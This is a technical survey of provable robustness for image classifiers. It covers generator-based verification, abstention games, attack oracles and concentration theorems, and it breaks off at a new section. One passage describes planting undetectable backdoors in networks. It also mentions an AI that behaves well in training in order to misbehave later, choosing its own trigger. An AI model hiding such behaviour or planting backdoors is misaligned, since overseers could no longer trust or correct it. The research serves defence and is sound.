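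The learned set covers a real altered image only if some z in the ball produces an image close to it. Wong and Kolter prove that a low training loss ensures this. The main step of their proof shows that if the squared error of the rebuilt image averages E over random latent vectors, any ball containing half of them includes at least one vector with an error of 2E or less. The rest of the proof allows for the difference between the two distributions, which makes the ball larger.

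The theorem covers only pairs for which the loss is low, which may exclude a new photograph or an unfamiliar kind of fog. It also does not stop the generator from producing unrealistic images. When Wong and Kolter learned lighting changes from a thousand indoor scenes, the worst cases at the largest radius had shadows dark enough to hide objects.

The third gap is that the theorem guarantees only that the learned set contains an image close to the actual corrupted one. For 12 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, including fog, snow and blur, the mean squared error of the closest generated image was 0.005 per value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 18 grey levels per value, or an ℓ2 distance of 3.9. The usual ℓ2 radius for robustness on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so a classifier could be right on the whole learned set and still fail on the actual foggy image.

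Training on the worst images generated from the learned set raised accuracy under attack from 17.8% for an ordinary network to 66.1%, at a latent radius of 3.9, which includes half of the real corruptions. Smoothing over latent vectors gave a certified accuracy of 39.4% at the same radius. At a radius of 10.2, which includes three quarters of the corruptions, the network trained on generated images still scored 55.6% under attack, but smoothing certified nothing.

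Another problem with the smoothing certificate is that it applies to a vote over variants of the clean image, while a classifier in use receives only the foggy image. A vote over variants of the foggy image may come out differently. TSS avoids this problem for brightness because brightening an image twice is the same as brightening it once by a larger amount. Generated fog does not combine this way, since adding it to a foggy image is not the same as choosing a different fog for the clean one.

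### Verifying the generator and classifier together

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, avoid this problem by proving the property without a vote. They join the generator to the classifier, so that the generated image becomes a hidden layer, and run a verifier on the combined network with the clean image fixed and only z varying. If the verifier finds a proof, the classifier itself correctly labels every image in the learned set.

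Image generators usually end with sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that keep pixel values between 0 and 1. A verifier cannot split a sigmoid into two linear cases as it can a ReLU. Wu and colleagues first enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample that the real network does not reproduce, the program adds a bound with a single bend to exclude that counterexample, then tries again.

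The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they could prove robust within 20 minutes each, for networks with ordinary training.

| Learned change | Latent radius 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |

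The radii are in standard deviations of the latent variables. A radius of 0.5 would contain 38% of random draws with one latent variable, but about one in 100,000 with eight. A version of the MNIST shear test in the 2026 competition has 792 inputs, and 784 of them are pixels, which leaves eight for the latent vector. So these proofs cover alterations very close to the average one and little of the real variety. In a separate test, training on generated shears raised the share proved at radius 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%, while adversarial training on norm balls reached 73.8%.

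### An aircraft that steers by camera

The method is more useful when the network controls a machine, because the requirement can then concern the machine's position instead of an image's label. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ degrees.

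The aircraft must stay on the runway and move towards the centre. Since nobody can define every possible image of a runway, Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generator that takes p, θ and two latent variables, which are meant to capture differences along the runway such as whether a centre-line dash is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs. The proof has four steps:

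1. Divide the possible positions and headings into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause.
3. From the equations of motion, list every cell the aircraft could reach at the next step.
4. Mark the cells that are off the runway, then keep marking any cell that can lead to a marked one. Every cell that remains unmarked is safe.

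For example, suppose the aircraft is 5 metres from the centre line and parallel to it, and the generated images could make the network estimate a distance between 4.5 and 5.8 metres. The steering angle then lies between −3.3 and −4.3 degrees, and the proof covers every outcome in that range. The estimate may be wrong in every frame, as long as the accumulated errors never take the aircraft off the runway. This requirement is less strict than correct labels throughout a norm ball, and closer to what airport operators would want to know.

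Katz and colleagues proved that, for all images the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the images were very simple. They were reduced from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey, and a small network that imitated the original generator replaced it. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway.

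Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) handle richer images in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They point out that the latent variables in earlier generators have no physical meaning. A competition benchmark based on the taxiing network, for example, uses values between −0.8 and 0.8. A proof for that range leaves out some of the values used in training, and nobody can tell which runway conditions those values represent. Their generator uses latent variables tied to measured quantities such as the lighting, so a range of values corresponds to a range of conditions. It reproduced unseen frames more accurately than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many weights.

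They tested their verifier on a car that brakes for an obstacle. With an existing generator of grey images, it settled every starting state, whereas the best earlier verifier left 38% undecided. With their own generator of colour images, for which nobody had previously reported results, it settled over 80%. These figures include cells of starting states in which the verifier found a crash, so they do not mean that the car is safe from 80% or 100% of starting states.

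### Whether the generator is right

All of these proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet runway or a skid mark, the proofs do not apply to runways with those features. A poor generator can make a proof easier by leaving out difficult images. One of the small generators that Katz and colleagues tried showed signs of mode collapse, a common fault in which a generator produces too little variety.

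Wu and colleagues accept this objection but point out that a failed proof is still informative because it comes with an image, which a person can check to see whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator produced something unrealistic. Missing conditions matter most when a proof succeeds, and in that case there is no such image to check.

Researchers can at least measure how well a generator covers real images. For each image in their training data, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator could produce for the same aircraft position. If every real image were within a distance r of a generated one, a proof that also covered a ball of radius r around each generated image would apply to the real camera. The norm balls would only need to cover the generator's errors, because the generator itself would model changes such as weather. This only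 works if r is small, and the distance of 3.9 for CIFAR-10 corruptions is much too large.

A competition benchmark uses a second network to check a generator. The generator draws a car at a requested distance, the second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate agrees with the request. But both networks could make the same mistake, which the proof would not detect.

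A statistical test can bound how often new images fall outside the measured coverage. If 3,000 fresh frames from the real camera all lie within r of the generated set, there is 95% confidence that fewer than one future frame in a thousand will lie farther away, provided the frames are independent draws from the conditions of use. This bound is less reassuring for a controller, which processes many frames. Ten minutes of taxiing at one frame per second takes 600 frames, and if one frame in a thousand were uncovered, the chance of meeting at least one would be 45%.

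A monitor could instead check each frame during use and hand control to a pilot when no generated image is close enough. This is practical for the taxiing network because there are only four inputs to search over. It would detect rain or an unfamiliar airport. But the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it can only check that a frame resembles a runway seen from some position. If a misleading mark makes the view from 5 metres off centre look like the view from the centre line, the frame passes the check and the controller steers as if the aircraft were on the centre line. Ruling this out requires a second measurement of position, such as satellite navigation.

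## Abstention, attack oracles and games

A simple form of abstention is to hand an aircraft over to its pilot when a frame looks unfamiliar. Some theorists use abstention and similar devices to prove guarantees without having to describe natural images. They define a game between an attacker and a defender, state what each side knows and may do, and prove a limit on how often the defender can lose. The proofs are complete, but they apply to a vision system only if it satisfies the game's assumptions.

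### Declining to answer on arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, place no limit on what the attacker may submit. Their game has two labels and three steps:

1. The defender trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from a distribution P.
2. The attacker, who knows h, the training data and the defender's algorithm, takes n fresh examples from P and replaces any number of them with inputs of any kind.
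3. The defender receives the whole batch without labels and chooses which inputs to answer.

The defender wants to give few wrong answers and reject few genuine examples. A defender who has to answer everything can't succeed, because an attacker who finds a single mistake can fill the batch with copies of it. Abstaining by judging each input separately has the same weakness, since the attacker can look for a mistake that the system accepts and copy that. But a defender who looks at the whole batch can notice that many inputs fall in a region with little training data.

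The algorithm, Rejectron, searches for another classifier of the same type as h that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test batch. If it finds one, it rejects every test input on which the two disagree, then searches again using the remaining inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The search is ordinary training on an artificial dataset that contains many copies of each training example with h's label and one copy of each remaining test input with the opposite of h's label.

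The proof assumes that the true labelling function f belongs to the class of functions the defender searches. Since h makes no mistakes on the training examples, f agrees with it there and is a possible rival. If h answered more than a fraction ε of the batch incorrectly, f would disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The defender does not need to know f. Rejections stay rare because no rival disagrees with h on a training example, and fresh examples from P resemble the training examples.

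For a class of VC dimension d, the error rate on the batch and the rejection rate on the fresh examples are both at most

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and as many test images, the bound is 10% if d is about 300. The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center. For a VC dimension of one million, a bound of 10% would take about 6.7 billion labelled images and as many unlabelled ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some classes, no method can succeed unless both numbers grow at least in proportion to d/ε².

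Rejectron itself would fail on ImageNet for a related reason. Large image networks can memorise arbitrary labels, so one of them could match h on every training image and still differ from it on the entire batch, including the genuine photographs. Rejectron would then reject everything.

A simplified version did work on handwritten letters. The attacker found one misclassified example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each example, slightly changing one pixel in every copy. SelectiveNet, an existing method that judges each image separately, rejected 24% of a test set containing these copies, hardly more than its 21% for ordinary letters, and mislabelled the copies. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish the training images from the test batch, and rejected the images it clearly identified as coming from the batch. This kept both errors and rejections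 low.

The theorem cannot limit how many altered inputs the defender rejects, so an attacker may be able to make the system reject every input they alter. A website that checks uploads once a day could send the rejected images to human reviewers, but a car can't wait for a batch of frames. Refusing to classify a stop sign is also useful only if the car has a safe fallback.

### Abstaining in feature space

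Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) need no batch in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, but they restrict the attacker. The attack takes place in feature space, the space of the numbers that a network's second-to-last layer computes from an image. A tiny change to the pixels can move these features a long way, so the attacker may move them any distance, but only within a random subspace, such as a line. The attacker knows the network, the image and the subspace. The true label stays the same.

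A classifier that must always answer loses this game, however well separated the classes are. For at least one class, the attacker's chance of success on nearly every example is close to one half or higher. Some class, say "cat", fills no more than half of a ball drawn around the data and much wider than it. Because the ball is so large, recentring it on a particular cat barely changes what it contains. A random point in the ball therefore has at least about an even chance of getting another label, and the attacker can reach such a point by moving far enough in a random direction.

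Abstention lets the defender leave most of the space unlabelled. The proposed rule returns the label of the nearest training example if it lies within a distance τ, and otherwise abstains. To cause an error, the attacker has to move the input within τ of a training example from another class. If such an example lies at distance r from the input in a space of k dimensions, a random line through the input passes within τ of it with probability at most (τ/r)^(k−1). For 512 dimensions and τ = 0.9r, this is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Even with 50,000 such examples, the probability that the line passes within τ of any of them is below 10⁻¹⁸.

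Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10, using 512 features from a network trained to place images of the same class close together. They computed the exact best attack along each random line.

| Rule | Abstains on clean images | Wrong on clean images | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, always answers | 0% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Nearest example, τ = 2 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 33.4% |
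| The same, without training examples near another class | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| Nearest example, τ = 3 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 60.5% |
| The same, without training examples near another class | 10.6% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The error rate of 33.4% is far above 10⁻¹⁸, so the real features did not meet the separation condition. In so many dimensions, the attack has a realistic chance of succeeding only if a training example of another class lies within τ or barely beyond it. Deleting training examples that lay too close to another class removed most of these targets but increased abstentions.

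The larger gap is between the random line assumed by the theorem and an attack on pixels. An attacker using gradients chooses the direction, and one who can steer an image's features straight to a training example of another class defeats the nearest-example rule. The theorem still covers limited steering, where no subspace is more than κ times as likely as it would be under a uniform choice. The error bound then grows roughly in proportion to κ and may still be tiny. Applying this to photographs would require proving that small pixel changes can't steer the features more precisely than κ allows, which would mean analysing the network over a whole set of images, much as a verifier does.

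### What a detector's claim implies

For norm balls, abstention is worth at most a factor of two in distance. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved this by turning any robust detector into an ordinary classifier. A detector here is a classifier that may reject inputs. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The new classifier works as follows:

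1. Run the detector, and if it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for a point that the detector accepts, and return that point's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search can always succeed, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any other point it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image and so at most ε from x, which means that the detector must label it correctly if it accepts it. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. (Error-correcting codes have the same property: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.)

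Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Searching a whole ball is impractical for a deep network, so neither construction is a usable defence. But they need no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. A detector should therefore arouse suspicion if its claimed results imply a classifier far better than the best known. He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed it. One CIFAR-10 detector's claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best existing one scored 30%. An MNIST detector was claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of 8.9, more than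 the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector.

Certified results fit the theory closely. At the time, the best certified CIFAR-10 classifier reached 39% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

Impossibility theorems that cover every classifier also apply to detectors, which may abstain, when the perturbation distance is doubled. In the model of strong and weak features by Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that may abstain faces the same tradeoff once the shift per value doubles from 0.015 to 0.03.

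The reduction doesn't contradict the larger benefits of abstention in the other two games. It requires a fixed detector and a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so that two changes of size ε/2 add up to at most ε. Rejectron's detector isn't fixed in advance because it depends on the batch, and moves in a random subspace can be any size. The reduction also doesn't cover adversarial patches, because two patches in different places can make a change that no single patch can.

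### Learning through an attack oracle

An attack oracle lets a learner train for robustness without knowing the perturbation set U. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either returns a member of U(x) that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that there is none. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, asked which classes can be learned this way for every possible U. (Learning with a known perturbation set is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

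Montasser and colleagues' simplest algorithm uses an online learner, which receives one example at a time and updates after each mistake. The algorithm queries the oracle on each training example in turn and passes every counterexample to the online learner. It stops after a full pass without a counterexample. If some classifier in the class is robust, the number of counterexamples is at most the Littlestone dimension L, the largest number of mistakes that anyone can force the best online learner to make. About L training examples and L² oracle queries are then enough, up to factors that depend on the desired accuracy. They also proved that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to L, so a class with infinite L can't be learned from such an oracle.

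L can be much larger than the VC dimension. For example, classifiers that label a number positive if it is above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, but an opponent can always pick the midpoint of the range where the threshold might be and declare the learner's answer wrong. Each mistake only halves the range, so the opponent can force 32 mistakes if the threshold is stored as a 32-bit number, and infinitely many if it can be any real number.

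For a network with a million 32-bit weights, L is at most 32 million, because a majority vote over all remaining settings of the weights eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. So L is finite for any network that runs on a computer, but a vote over 2^32,000,000 settings is impossible to compute in practice. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not be easy to implement.

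A perfect oracle for a norm ball would be a verifier that always finishes. For fog or for changes that people don't notice, whoever supplies the oracle, instead of the learner, has to state the right property by specifying U, the set of allowed perturbations.

Montasser and colleagues also consider two weaker kinds of access. The first is access to an imperfect attack program, such as PGD. About L examples and questions are again enough, but the guarantee covers only future attacks by an unchanged version of the same program, so a classifier trained this way against PGD would have no guarantee against AutoAttack.

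The second kind of access is a live attacker, who knows the current classifier and attacks a sequence of new examples. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered input, obtains its true label and updates the classifier. The theorem bounds the total number of successful attacks in terms of L. The learner doesn't need an explicit description of U, because the successful attacks reveal enough of it. This could suit a copyright filter, where the rights holder of a boxing match can report each pirated stream that gets through, but not a car's vision system, where a single successful attack may cause a crash.

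### Hidden backdoors and random triggers

In the games above, the defender trains the network, but many organisations use networks trained by someone else. The supplier could plant a backdoor, which makes the network misbehave only on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a network can pass every efficient robustness test without being robust. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone with a secret key can slightly alter any input to change the network's answer, while nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. For some training methods, this is true even if the tester can read all the weights.

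This also limits verifiers. A sound verifier can't certify the backdoored network on a ball that contains the altered input, because the certificate would be false. If an efficient, sound verifier could certify the honest network, it could be used to distinguish the two networks, which the theorem rules out. Such a verifier must therefore nearly always fail on the honest network too, even if that network is robust. The result concerns specially built networks, so it doesn't prevent anyone from certifying networks they have trained to be certifiable.

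Even if nobody can detect a backdoor by examining the network, it may be possible to detect the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class, which must differ from f at x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
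4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function and draw more inputs from the distribution, but has no true labels. The trigger x* must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that differ on a few inputs, call either one the original, and pick a trigger on which they disagree. The defender could then do no better than guess.

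With unlimited computation, the defender's best probability of winning is 1 − d·ε, up to a constant factor on d·ε, where d is the class's VC dimension. To achieve this, the defender samples about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and learns a new function from them. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss every point where f and f* differ. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the given input, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

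For a class with a VC dimension of a million and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, the proof gives the defender about a 98% chance of winning. But the proof needs about a thousand votes, each of which would require learning from 200 million inputs. Its learning procedure also takes exponential time, although ordinary training might work as an approximation.

If a class can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently, because the defender can use the efficient learner in the vote. Christiano and colleagues proved that some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, in a model of computation where every program can consult the same random function. Their more natural example is decision trees with uniformly random inputs, where each input follows a path of yes-or-no questions to a leaf that gives the answer. A leaf 30 questions deep receives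 about one input in a billion. Few random inputs reach such a leaf in an ordinary tree of moderate size, but a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to use a deep one. The defender can therefore detect the backdoor by checking how deep the given input goes, without learning anything.

If certain cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of general programs of moderate size, because an attacker can hide a backdoor in such a program so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. It is not known whether an efficient defender can protect shallow circuits, which are hard to learn under a cryptographic assumption.

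This game models a vision system only if the attacker has no influence over the trigger. An attacker who chooses which glasses to wear in front of a face-recognition camera does have influence. ARC acknowledges a similar problem with the application that motivated the work, detecting an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. Such a system would choose when to misbehave, so the trigger would not be random.

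### Correcting answers without detecting attacks

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, let the attacker choose the input but assume much more about the true labels. They aim for mitigation, which means producing a good answer without having to determine whether the network is faulty. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo n is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defender can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. Each answer is wrong about 15% of the time, so all three are right more than half the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right. Targeting one particular sum doesn't help an attacker, because the defender is very unlikely to compute it directly.

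The 2024 paper applies this to learned models whose true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and to some other simple classes. Randomised smoothing also runs a network on random inputs, but they all lie near the original, so a malicious supplier could make the network mislabel all the inputs in that neighbourhood. The smoothing certificate would then be valid, but for the wrong label. Using the newer method on photographs would require a rule for working out one photograph's label from the labels of unrelated ones. Adding two photographs doesn't provide such a rule, because the label of the sum doesn't follow from the labels of the parts.

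Whether mitigation is easier than detection depends on the task. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares the two in a game where a defender trains and publishes a model, and an attacker with fewer training examples then submits any inputs. A detector must flag inputs on which the published model is wrong. A mitigator may compute new answers and may also flag inputs.

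For classification, detection and mitigation are equivalent. A defender who has a mitigator can compare its label with the published model's and flag any disagreement, since two different labels can't both be right. Unlike Tramèr's reduction, this requires no search and involves no distance, partly because the mitigator may also abstain.

The equivalence between detection and mitigation can fail for tasks with many valid outputs. Describing a photograph is such a task, since two different descriptions may both be correct. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that certain advanced cryptographic tools exist. If training takes K examples, the mitigator needs only about √K fresh ones when the input arrives. The task consists of encrypted and signed messages, so the result does not establish that the equivalence fails for image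 descriptions.

### Whether the attacker or the defender has more computation

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that every classification task has at least one of three things: a defence, a hidden watermark that lets a network's owner recognise the network, or a transferable attack. A transferable attack produces inputs that every defender with a given amount of computation misclassifies and cannot tell apart from ordinary data. If the hypothesis class has bounded VC dimension, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computation.

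A later version of the 2025 paper by Gluch and Goldwasser, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, removes the watermark from the list when the stronger side has about the square of the other's computing budget. The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game between all programs of limited size, which always has a value. If the value favours the attacker, a mixture of a few attacks fools every small defender. If it favours the defender, a mixture of a few defenders provides the defence.

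That version also contains a simple example of a transferable attack. Each ordinary input contains its label in both plain and encrypted form, and the encrypted copy determines the true label. A learner that reads the plain label is always right on ordinary data. An attacker can encrypt one label and write a random plain label beside it. Without the secret key, no efficient defender can find the true label or notice the mismatch. Photographs differ because people can read the true label without any key.

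The theorem doesn't establish whether ImageNet has a defence or a transferable attack. Głuch and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that if a defence exists, a defender can build one with about the square of the attacker's computation. Against an attacker who uses 10¹² operations, the defender would use about 10²⁴, a trillion times as many.

The later version also proves that, for one artificial generative task, a defender who computes after seeing the input can succeed where no fixed model can. But in 2022 Francesco Croce and colleagues tested image-classifier defences that do extra computation on each input and, as Gluch and Goldwasser note, found that none improved on fixed models under attacks designed for those defences.

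### What the assumptions leave unsolved

These theorems don't require a definition of a cat, but most of them assume something that may be nearly as hard to establish. Rejectron assumes that its function class contains one that correctly classifies everything the attacker submits, which is a stronger requirement than the existence of a classifier that is robust in a small norm ball. This assumption can be relaxed, but the guarantee is then weaker. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the best function in the class may be wrong on a share η of both the training and test distributions, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below √(η/8), which is about 11% for η = 10%.

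Freezing a network and applying Rejectron only to a linear classifier on its last 300 features would reduce the VC dimension to 301, small enough for a bound of about 10% with ImageNet's training set. But a linear function of those features is unlikely to label both clean and attacked images correctly, because adversarial examples work by moving an image's features across the boundary between classes. A larger class of functions is more likely to contain one that does, but it needs far more data. Features that don't change under attack would remove this tradeoff, but obtaining them is the original robustness problem.

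Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. Anyone can measure how far apart the classes are in feature space, as the CIFAR-10 experiment did indirectly, and delete training examples until the gap is wide enough. Verifiers already act as nearly perfect oracles for small networks and norm balls. But no test on past images can establish that a hypothesis class contains the right answer for whatever an attacker submits next.

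The objection mostly doesn't apply to Tramèr's reduction, because the reduction holds for any data and any network. It can't certify a photograph, but a reviewer can use it to reject an implausible claim before anyone finds an attack that breaks it. The work on arbitrary inputs also has a practical lesson that doesn't depend on its bounds. A service that keeps the images it receives can compare them with its training data and detect a large number of near-copies, which no certificate for a single image would reveal.

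## Whether a robust classifier exists for natural images

Most guarantees for classifiers assume that an accurate and robust classifier exists in the class being searched. Several theorems from 2018 cast doubt on this by proving that, in many high-dimensional spaces, any classifier with a small error rate is fragile because almost every input lies close to an error. If photographs met the assumptions of these theorems, no verifier or training method could produce useful guarantees for them.

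### Why a small error can be close to everything

Suppose images were pure noise, with d independent values drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A classifier is wrong on some region E, which has probability μ. An attacker who can move an input by up to a distance r succeeds if the input lies within r of E, so we need the probability that it does.

The calculation is short when E is a half-space, for example all inputs whose first value is below −t. Then μ = Φ(−t), where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The enlarged region contains every input whose first value is below −t + r, so its probability is

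Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r).

Every shape grows at least as fast as a half-space of the same Gaussian probability. Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson, and separately Christer Borell, proved this result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, in the 1970s. It follows from an older result that every region on a sphere grows at least as fast as a round cap of the same area. If a sphere has far more than d dimensions and a suitable radius, the first d coordinates of a random point on it behave like d independent Gaussian draws, and a cap becomes a half-space in those coordinates.

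With an error rate of 1%, half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, and 99% lie within 4.65. These distances don't depend on the number of dimensions d, but a typical input has length √d, which is about 388 for ImageNet. For half of all inputs, an attacker therefore has to change the input by at most 0.6% of its length. Better accuracy helps very little, since an error rate of one in a million raises the median distance only to 4.75.

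Existing certificates prove that photographs do not behave like the noise model. Pixel values in photographs have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the range from black to white, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 corresponds to 4 in the noise model. If no label covers more than half of the inputs, the inequality implies that fewer than one input in 2,000 could keep its label everywhere within that radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified the correct label at this radius for 64 of 100 ImageNet photographs.

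Correlation between pixels explains much of the difference. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extended the inequality to Gaussian data with correlated values. For ℓ2 changes, the extended inequality divides r by the largest standard deviation in any direction. If the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 0.15, images vary along the brightness direction with a standard deviation of 0.15 × 388, or about 58. If a classifier is wrong only on the darkest 1% of images, enlarging its error region by an ℓ2 distance of 3 raises the region's probability from 1% to just 1.15%.

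### Spheres, cubes and smooth generators

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the geometry on an artificial task, training networks to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions. One network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But a gradient search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

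"Adversarial Spheres" studied classifiers that separate two concentric spheres in n dimensions. It proved that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. The trained networks came close to this limit. Doubling the limit for a classifier with a 1% error rate would require reducing that rate to about two in a million.

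The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues found one. A simple network that squares the output of its hidden units learned a perfect boundary when trained on a fresh supply of points. When trained on only a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes. A robust classifier therefore exists for this task, but we can't tell from test accuracy whether training has produced it.

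Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, generalised the argument to any space with concentration of measure, meaning that almost every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. They proved that about half of the inputs lie a short distance from the error region, and that nearly all inputs lie a short distance from that half. The theorem covers any input made of n independent parts, where an attacker needs to change only about √n of them. It assumes that the classifier makes some errors and that the inputs are concentrated, but they left open whether photographs are concentrated in this sense.

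Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for an initial error. They consider the cube of all possible images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where uniform noise has density 1. If the classifier gives the class's label to no more than half of the cube, a random image of the class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of another label, with probability at least

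1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) corrected the formula to this form in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They also extended the theorem to attackers who want one particular wrong label. If that label covers at least a thousandth of the cube, the attacker has to move only about 1.5 further, regardless of the dimension.

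For uniform noise, U = 1 and fewer than one image in a million is safe at ε = 2. For photographs, U is enormous. If the images of a class filled a box only 1% narrower than the cube in each of its 150,528 dimensions, the box's volume would be 0.99^150,528, or about e^−1513. U would then be at least e^1513, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 22. Real photographs occupy a far smaller volume than this box because the values of neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

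Shafahi and colleagues also proved that high dimension alone does not make images vulnerable to attack. If every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, the ℓ2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier and the ℓ2 norm of the image both grow by a factor of exactly b. They say that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

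In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that images come from a smooth generator, which turns a list of d Gaussian numbers into a picture, so the Gaussian inequality applies to that list. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor of L, and no label covers more than half of the images, a change of length 2L is enough to alter the label of over 80% of them. When images are scaled so that their typical length is about √d, this change is small if L is much less than √d.

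Using a generator with 100 input numbers trained on CIFAR-10, they estimated that for any classifier, a change of at most 10% of an image's ℓ2 norm is enough to alter the label of at least a quarter of images. For an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, this is an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, over five times the radius normally used for CIFAR-10. The corresponding distance for an adversarially trained network was 0.2% of the norm, so the bound does not rule out networks fifty times as robust.

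The altered image in this theorem also comes from the generator, so it may be a genuine picture of something else. If a generator can smoothly turn an image of a cat into one of a dog, people must also change their answer at some point. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people are robust to small changes, a smooth generator with many input numbers can't be a correct model of photographs.

### How concentrated real images are

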